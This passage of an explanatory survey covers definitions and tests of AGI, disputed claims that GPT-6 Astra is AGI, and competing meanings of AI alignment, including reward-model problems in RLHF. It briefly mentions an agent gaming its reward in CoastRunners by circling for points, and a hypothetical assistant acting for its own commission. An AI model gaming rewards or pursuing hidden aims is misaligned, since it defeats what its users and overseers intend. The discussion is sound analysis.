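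These numbers are low partly because of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, which should make its geometric mean 0, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16. Counting a zero as 1% would have given about 39. Fourati also notes that 24 is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

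His basic complaint is still a good one, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede it. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which supports Fourati's averages better than it supports simple addition. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still have "amnesia", and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the job. A translator can forget a letter the day after translating it, but an assistant running a six-month project has to remember what happened last week.

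The weights are also a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that others could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but keeps only five domains and gives half of the total score to sensorimotor ability (perceiving and moving), so a system without that ability could score at most 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

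### Learning instead of skill

Most of the abilities in these lists are skills a system already has when the test begins. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do far more, but the child may pick up new things faster. A list of skills favours the adult, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet would judge both by how they learn.

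Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes into account the system's priors, meaning the knowledge it starts with; its experience, such as training data or practice; and generalization difficulty, which is roughly how far the new tasks differ from what the system has already met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and study the same hundred tax returns, and Congress then rewrites the tax code, the system that copes better with the new rules is more intelligent by this definition.

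This answers the worry that a system might succeed through preparation alone. Chollet argues that unlimited priors or experience let developers produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that barely generalizes. Skill is only the output of intelligence, so a test of intelligence has to control for priors and experience.

The ARC-AGI tests try to do this. In the original puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only "core knowledge", such as a basic grasp of objects and counting, so that being well read gives no advantage. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, uses small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, guess the goal and work out how the game behaves.

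ARC Prize, the organisation that runs these tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill that people can, at least as efficiently as they do. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize measures efficiency in the games by counting actions. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. A system that needs fewer actions has learned from less experience of the game.

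But counting actions controls only for experience during the game. A model has already had an enormous amount of training, which may have included similar puzzles. Chollet's definition treats that training as part of what the system started with, but the action count leaves it out. People also start with knowledge and abilities from evolution and childhood, and there is no agreed way to compare these with a model's training.

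Efficiency can also be measured by cost instead of the number of actions. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, mostly for their time. It estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less. A system could cost less per game than the players were paid and still cost much more than the brain's electricity.

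Some people doubt that learning efficiency is a single ability. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* questions whether the same skill is involved in learning to drive in a few dozen hours, solving an ARC puzzle from two examples, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Although GPT-6 Astra has beaten the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize does not call it AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not.

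### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on human tests. Informally, they describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices and changes its guess will earn more, so learning raises its score without a separate test for it.

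The formal version adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), for all μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. (In Majumdar's formula for generality, μ was a distribution of tasks.)
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
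- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Some weighting is unavoidable because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, nobody can average equally over infinitely many environments, but this one favours simple environments very heavily. Almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that they have almost no effect on the score. The score also cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can work out K for every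 environment.

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language, which Legg and Hutter fix by choosing a "reference machine". The choice of machine hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity alone, because switching machines changes every length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translation program. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

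Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left button, they construct a reference machine that puts most of the weight on one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent presses the left button, but gives no reward ever again once the agent presses anything else. With a suitable machine of this kind, the left-button agent scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the original machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

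Even if nobody would choose such a contrived machine, some machine must be chosen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats a suggestion from Legg and Hutter to pick the universal machine with the fewest internal states. That would settle the ranking, but the rule would need justification, and it is not clear why the machine with the fewest states should favour the environments that matter to people. Leike and Hutter saw no accepted way to identify a natural machine. So the formula is exact, but its results depend on a separate judgement about which machine to use.

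### General relative to what?

Reference machines, Chollet's scope and ten points per ability are all ways of deciding how much each task counts. Majumdar argues that this decision is unavoidable, because "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker names a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget. He lists nine conditions that an AGI must meet under those choices, including breadth, transfer from old tasks to new ones, robustness and well-calibrated confidence.

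His case rests partly on the "no free lunch" results in learning theory. Suppose a program predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. If every possible string is equally likely, the next digit is 0 half the time whatever came before, so every method is right half the time. A method can beat chance only if the strings have patterns and the method suits them. No learner can therefore be good at everything without making assumptions about the world.

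Majumdar's theorem that generality is relative is proved by choosing one task the system does well and one it does badly. The system can pass a test that puts all the weight on the first task, but fails if all the weight is on the second. The proof is correct, but nobody would call a test with one task a test of generality, so the theorem doesn't show that reasonable task distributions give different results. Less extreme examples support his case better. The system that was good at desk tasks and poor at physical ones got quite different generality scores under two defensible weightings.

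His claim about fragility is weaker. He writes that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make an AGI stop being one. But his proof adds weight to a task the system fails, and the added weight has to exceed the failure rate the definition allows. If an AGI may fail 5% of tasks, the proof requires a shift of more than 5%. A tiny shift can disqualify a system that is already at the limit, but that is true of any pass mark.

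Majumdar also proves that no program can correctly decide for every possible system whether that system is an AGI. The same is true of almost any interesting question about what programs do, including whether a program sorts lists correctly. Programmers still know what correct sorting is, and they can often prove that a particular program sorts correctly.

"General" means little without a specified distribution of tasks, just as "fast" means little without a distance and a surface. This objection is sound but limited, because runners have agreed on the 100 metres and people who argue about AGI could likewise agree on a distribution of tasks. Most of them propose the range of things that humans can do.

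### Whether people are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject that standard. They argue that people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. He is brilliant compared with other people, but computers beat him easily, and writing a program that does so is no longer difficult. By that measure, they say, all humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is just less bad than the others. People are also worse at echolocation than some animals.

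Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that an earlier form of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is "extremely general" because it can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time and limited memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable. This kind of generality therefore doesn't distinguish people from very simple machines.

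But using human breadth as the standard doesn't need such a strong defence. Hendrycks and colleagues use it because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Chollet also wants to compare general AI with humans, while granting that humans are general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but in ordinary English something can be general and still have limits. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery. This part of the disagreement is about what the word "general" means. People are general by definition if it means "about as broad as a person", but nothing is general if it means "good at every possible task".

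Goldfeder and colleagues expect that objection and reply that the name of a field's final goal matters, because a bad one can lead researchers to imitate people when they could aim for more. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This definition still relies on the list of human tasks, and also on usefulness, which they leave undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as options. Speed of learning depends on what is being learned, so their measure needs a choice of tasks as much as the others do.

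They also predict that specialised systems will beat broad ones, which does not depend on the meaning of "general". Their reason is that computing power and training are limited, so a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist. Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict protein structures. They admit that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have something in common. Engineers can find out how much folding proteins and folding laundry have in common by building both kinds of system.

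## One system, several verdicts: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, some prominent people had said it was AGI and others had said it plainly was not, although they all had access to the same published results.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg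 Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. He had already declared AGI on a podcast in March. Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that AGI then meant the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, a test that his September post didn't mention. Gary Marcus, a scientist and sceptic of generative AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive and complained that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

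In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, was blunter, saying in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

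### How one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players have to work out unfamiliar games without instructions. It scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize explains that in the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. A person in this situation would forget every thought they hadn't written in a notebook. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

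In the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the user set it to do. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra therefore seems to have failed in the standard harness largely because it lost track of its own work, and less because it couldn't understand the games.

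吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "What would count as AGI really arriving?"), accepts both scores as real but interprets 62.7% as closer to the ability of the model alone and 99.9% as the ability of a specially optimized system. That is mostly right, though even the lower score doesn't measure the model alone, because the standard harness is also software and supplies the notebook.

Which score to use depends on the question. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The system a customer would use is a better guide to what Astra can do for that customer. For a verdict on AGI, Burnell and colleagues' rule of judging the whole system favours the 99.9% score. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra falls well short. That requirement seems a little harsh as a comparison with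 people, because the human players didn't lose their train of thought between moves.

Both scores date from September 2026, when ARC Prize said its leaderboard would show results from both harnesses, each clearly labelled.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and concludes that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test.

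The proposals go back to Turing's imitation game. They include the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers can't explain by its design, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which a robot passes by making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society's table included evidence only from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed aspects of general intelligence either.

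The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes. 吴 concludes that Astra does best when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, which is also what Marcus expected. The percentages alone are weak evidence for this because the tests differ in difficulty, so 41% on AutomationBench could be a poor score or better than most people would get.

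The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The result is strong evidence of OpenAI's progress, but Astra did only the second step.

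The comparison includes a criterion that Marcus himself cited against Huang. It comes from a bet of December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected faster progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be "strong evidence" for the G in AGI:

- Four are tasks that one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
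- Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four would stretch the most capable people: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide the bet. The tasks can't be split among ten completely separate systems, and adapting a system to a task should take no more than about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. The two men left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

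The bet sets a high bar, because an AI that matched ordinary adults and experts on the first six tasks would still need two of the last four, which very few people could manage. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate, because he co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which asks only for the abilities of a well-educated adult. But the bet is older than that definition. Under the bet's wording, eight successes would count as evidence for generality, but seven wouldn't count as evidence against it, so the list is better suited to supporting a "yes" than a "no".

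Others have still used the list to argue that AGI has not been achieved. Roytburg presents it as a way of making the well-educated-adult standard concrete, and quotes the economist Basil Halperin as saying that by that standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". But the list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which few well-educated adults could do. Halperin's trial used the older GPT-5.6, which needed three hours of supervision to move his playlists to Spotify. Marcus was more cautious about Astra, writing in a passage reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see how Astra did.

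### The verdict under each definition

The table applies the main definitions of AGI to Astra as people knew it in September 2026. "Undecidable" means the published evidence does not show whether Astra meets the definition.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad ability that comes with language | Met | The best language models of 2023 already met it |
| DeepMind's grid: Emerging AGI | Met | ChatGPT was already at this level in 2023 |
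| DeepMind's grid: Competent AGI | Undecidable | There is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare Astra with skilled adults |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | Undecidable | The tests cover only a small part of paid work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 points over ten abilities | Undecidable | The project's website lists no score for Astra |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not met | Astra falls short in the harness where ARC Prize thinks an AGI should succeed |
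| Nilsson's employment test | Not met | The jobs include dishwasher and roofer's helper |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Undecidable | Nobody can calculate the score, and the formula has no pass mark |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight tasks out of ten | Undecidable | The judges have not ruled on Astra |

More testing, such as giving Astra the tests for all ten abilities, could settle some of the undecided cases. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories, and if Astra does too, its total can't exceed 90. Forrester gives some reason to expect a 0, observing that Astra lost what it had learned during the games when the run ended.

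The Charter's requirement of high autonomy is harder to settle, because the answer depends on how much failure an employer will accept. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026; roughly, "GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours if the required success rate was 50%, but for only 70 minutes if it was 80%. Someone could call Astra highly or barely autonomous, depending on which figure they used.

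Forrester also judged Astra to be AGI, using a definition it had published in August 2025. It said Astra had reached the first of four stages, "competent AGI". Publishing the criteria in advance was sensible, but this stage only requires a system to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". That leaves out most of what "general" usually means, and Forrester's own broader definition refers to acting autonomously across domains.

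By contrast, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. Her premise seems right, but it is a better reason to conclude that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI than to conclude that it isn't.

### Three explanations of the disagreement

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving explains the problem with a driving metaphor, in which a vague destination seems incoherent only as the driver gets close. A driver going from Denver to Chicago can follow the same road for most of the journey whether "Chicago" means the airport, the suburbs or a street downtown, but has to choose between them near the city. Similarly, "AGI" may have been a good name for a distant goal even though it was never precise enough to determine when anyone had reached it.

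Vagueness explains some of the disagreement about Astra. Brockman treats the threshold for AGI as blurry when he guesses that it lies somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. The choice between Emerging and Competent AGI is also partly a choice of where to draw a line on one scale. If all the disagreement were like this, people could pick a line for each purpose and lose little. But some of the people arguing about Astra mean different things by AGI. Nilsson's test, for example, requires physical work, so no amount of progress at mathematics or office software will pass it.

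Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years ago. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he separates generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He argues that predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model trained to do it can attempt an open-ended range of requests. He complains that people who now say "AGI" often mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

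On that view, much of the dispute comes from ambiguity, which speakers could clear up by saying what they mean. It also has the odd consequence that September's claim that Astra is AGI would be true but several years late. The weak point is the inference that a model able to attempt anything is general. A model that accepts every request and fails at most of them has broad coverage but little ability, and people can reasonably want more before they call it general. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser also interviewed, wants a system that learns better than people do after reading far less, so more skill gained from more reading wouldn't satisfy him.

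In June 2026, before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones argued that the main definitions of AGI measure different quantities. He sorted them into five families by what they count as an achievement, and rated how well a typical member of each would serve as a public standard.

| Family | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
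| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels, as in DeepMind's grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He refuses to add up the ratings. He also records who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. He thinks a financial interest doesn't make a claim false but does matter when people choose a public standard. Marcus's question to Huang was therefore a good reason to ask for a definition, but it wasn't evidence about Astra.

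Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. On that basis, the systems could qualify only under the first family. The result was unclear under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the systems did not qualify under the other three.

The ratings should be treated with caution because he chose, grouped and scored the definitions alone. He acknowledges this and asks for independent scorers. Another scorer might well disagree with, for instance, his "high" testability rating for the profile of mental abilities, given the choices it leaves to evaluators. He also designed the new groups himself when he regrouped the definitions to check whether his main result held.

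His prediction that better results alone would not end the argument has held up well so far. As evidence about efficient learning, he cited the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, which was 24%. A year later Astra scored close to the maximum on the next version of the test, and people still disagreed. 虎嗅网 argues instead that the disagreement would have ended if Astra had really crossed the threshold, but that would follow only if everyone had the same threshold in mind.

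Some of the parties would disagree less if they said which quantity they meant. Agüera y Arcas could say that Astra handles an open-ended range of requests, and ARC Prize could say that it hasn't shown it can learn every human skill as efficiently as people do, without contradicting each other. Marcus and Huang would probably still argue, because Marcus objects to who gets to award the title as well as to what it means. He called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". That part of the dispute resembles Gallie's contest over "the champions", because AGI is an honour as well as a description, and no benchmark can determine which achievement most deserves that honour.

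Marcus's question about robustness is different because it is a question of fact. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization, meaning careful tuning of the instructions given to the model. Testers can check Astra's robustness without agreeing on what AGI means, by giving it long, messy tasks that nobody has tuned it for and counting the failures.

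## Alignment: what a system should conform to

The term "aligned", like "general", is imprecise. It does not specify what a system is aligned with, so people discussing the same system may mean the user's orders, the user's welfare or a society's moral rules. They can disagree about this target even if they agree on whether the system's outputs or its internal goals must conform to it.

### Six targets and one order of cigarettes

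In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. An invented example shows how they differ. A woman tells her AI assistant in January that she wants to stop smoking, but she keeps buying one carton of cigarettes every second Friday. Once, she buys three cartons because two are for friends. A fortnight later she types, "Reorder my cigarettes."

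| Target | The assistant does | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | Repeats the last order: three cartons |
| Expressed intentions | what she means | Orders one carton |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | Orders one carton every second Friday, even if she forgets to ask |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | Holds the order and offers nicotine patches, if it concludes that she would then want to quit |
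| Interests | what is objectively best for her | Refuses the order for the sake of her health, even if she would still want to smoke on reflection |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Respects her decision, or gives more weight to the son who breathes her smoke |

Hardly any researchers want a system that follows instructions to the letter. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel also mentions an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* by going round in circles collecting points, without ever finishing the race.

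A system that understands intentions would avoid such mistakes, but intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and they can conflict. The smoker intends both to smoke this week and to quit, and the assistant can't serve both intentions. Gabriel adds that a very fast system will often have to act before anyone has formed a relevant intention.

Revealed preferences are attractive because an assistant can observe purchases, but many different sets of preferences would produce the same behaviour. The smoker's orders could come from a woman who enjoys smoking or from one who hates it and can't stop. People also want things that harm them, want to control what others do, and learn to want less when they have never had much. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, partly because people click on links that do them no good.

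Informed preferences would not rest on simple errors, such as a belief that "light" cigarettes are safe. But somebody has to work out what a smoker who knew the facts would want, and observation alone can't show that. Information also doesn't guarantee good aims. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a perfectly informed and logical person can have any goal, including self-harm. Other philosophers hold that reason rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals are worthless.

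People disagree less about interests. Most accept that health, shelter, education and relationships are good for a person. Autonomy is usually included too, so refusing the order would serve one of the smoker's interests but harm another. Gabriel's main objection is that an action can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, as stealing sometimes is. Aligning a system with interests also doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether animals and future people count.

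Gabriel prefers moral principles because they can combine the other targets. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, the assistant would follow the smoker's wishes unless doing so harmed somebody else. It would order the carton, and its only reason to hesitate would be the effect on her son. But there are many reasonable principles, and no obvious person or body to choose among them.

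*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's idea of a value is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Researchers could then ask people which criteria they used in past choices. That is an improvement, but it would not necessarily produce an answer, because the smoker might name both staying healthy for her son and deciding things for herself.

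### Trying to do what the operator wants

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a much narrower definition in 2018, now known as intent alignment. Under this definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He had in mind a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer but may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or buy apples when the employer prefers oranges. Knowing more would make this assistant more useful but not more aligned.

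The definition leaves out competence on purpose. Suppose one AI assistant orders the cigarettes because it believes the smoker has put off quitting, while another buys patches because it believes she would regret the cigarettes. One of them has misjudged her, but both are intent-aligned. A third buys patches like the second, but it is not aligned with her because it does so only to earn commission from a pharmacy.

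The definition also doesn't require the operator's wishes to be good, so an AI that sincerely helps a fraudster write scam messages to pensioners counts as aligned with the fraudster.

The case for such a narrow definition is that it isolates what may be the most dangerous failure. A powerful AI trying to help will make mistakes, but it will try to notice and correct them, and ask when unsure. An AI trying to do something else has no such reason to cooperate, and greater competence makes it more dangerous.

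A well-meaning AI could still do great damage, for instance by giving its operator moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong. Christiano described the problems his definition excluded as much less urgent. He later regretted this, because he thought a definition should not be used to decide which research comes first.

Christiano also called the definition extremely imprecise. One problem is the word "trying", because developers can't infer a system's motives from its training objective alone. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. Christiano considered "what the operator wants" even more problematic, and thought that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem. That phrase could refer to at least three of Gabriel's targets: intentions, revealed preferences and informed preferences. Two evaluators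 could therefore agree about everything the second assistant did and why, and still disagree about whether it was trying to do what the smoker wanted.

### Aiming a system and choosing its goal

Many people use "alignment" in a broader sense that also requires good goals. In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, the blogger Roko proposes separate words for the two halves of the problem. Aimability is making AI systems that do what their creator, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad. Goalcraft is working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. The fraudster's assistant achieves aimability but not goalcraft.

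Aimability is close to intent alignment, but an aimable system has to do what people intend, while an intent-aligned one only has to try. The assistant that buys apples by mistake is therefore intent-aligned but not perfectly aimable.

In Twitter polls that Roko ran, respondents split fairly evenly over whether "alignment" meant making AI aimable or making it good. The polls are weak evidence about anyone outside Roko's audience, but they show how easily two people can talk past each other. If one person calls a model aligned because it does what its users intend, and another calls it misaligned because some users intend harm, they disagree only about what "aligned" means, and using the two new words would resolve the disagreement.

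Roko also claims that the two problems are mostly independent, much as an engineer can build a good engine without knowing where the driver wants to go. Gabriel is sceptical of a similar idea, which he calls the "simple thesis", that researchers can solve the technical problem now and load whatever values they like later. His example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a total reward. This method resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. The method fits less well with rights, which forbid doing certain things to a person however much others would gain. A company that trains an assistant to maximise total customer satisfaction may then find it hard to guarantee that the assistant will never sacrifice one customer's privacy to please a thousand others.

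This doesn't make the distinction useless. It means that an engineer's choice of training method may already favour some goals over others.

### Whose wishes count

Roko's definition of aimability mentions a creator, a developer, an owner and a user, who may intend different things. People outside these roles may bear the consequences. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a fully transparent system with a well-specified objective can still be misaligned because it serves one group to the detriment of another. He frames the question as whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

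*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. If the aim is to please users, the model should generate them, but the writers of the stories might reasonably expect a veto.

Even when everyone agrees on whose wishes should count, those wishes may not combine into one consistent ranking. Suppose three users are choosing how an assistant should respond to people who want to quit smoking but ask for cigarettes. The assistant could order the cigarettes without comment (A), order them and mention the plan to quit (B), or wait a day before ordering them (C).

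- The first user dislikes interference and ranks the options A-B-C.
- The second wants a reminder above all and ranks them B-C-A.
- The third would welcome the delay but can't stand lectures, and ranks them C-A-B.

Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, named after the 18th-century French mathematician, and it arises even though each user's own preferences are consistent. If the developer adopts the ranking A-B-C, it overrules the two users who prefer C to A. With B-C-A it overrules the two who prefer A to B, and with C-A-B the two who prefer B to C. With any of the other three rankings, it overrules two majorities.

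This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each reply a single score. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. These scores can't form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C.

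The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the reward. In the cycle, two thirds of users prefer A to B, which would require A's reward to be about 0.69 higher. B's would have to be 0.69 higher than C's for the same reason. The model would then predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when in fact only a third do. The best compromise is to give all three behaviours the same reward, which predicts an even split on every pair. The reward then gives the chatbot no reason to choose one behaviour over another, and small accidents, such as which users took part, could decide the result.

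### What standard reward training gets wrong

There are difficulties besides cycles. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward training against two axioms, or basic requirements, for fair voting. If everyone prefers one reply to another, Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank that reply higher. If the majorities do not form a cycle and some ranking agrees with all of them, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce that ranking if it can.

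They prove that standard training can break both rules if the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a reply's features. The result covers the Bradley–Terry model and a broad class of similar methods. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the proof relies on two nearly identical replies that every voter ranks the same way. In a smaller invented example that works similarly, five users rank four replies, and the reward depends only on a reply's length and number of safety warnings.

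| Reply | Warnings | Length compared with S | Three users' ranking | Two users' ranking | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 100 words longer | 1st | 4th | 0.51 |
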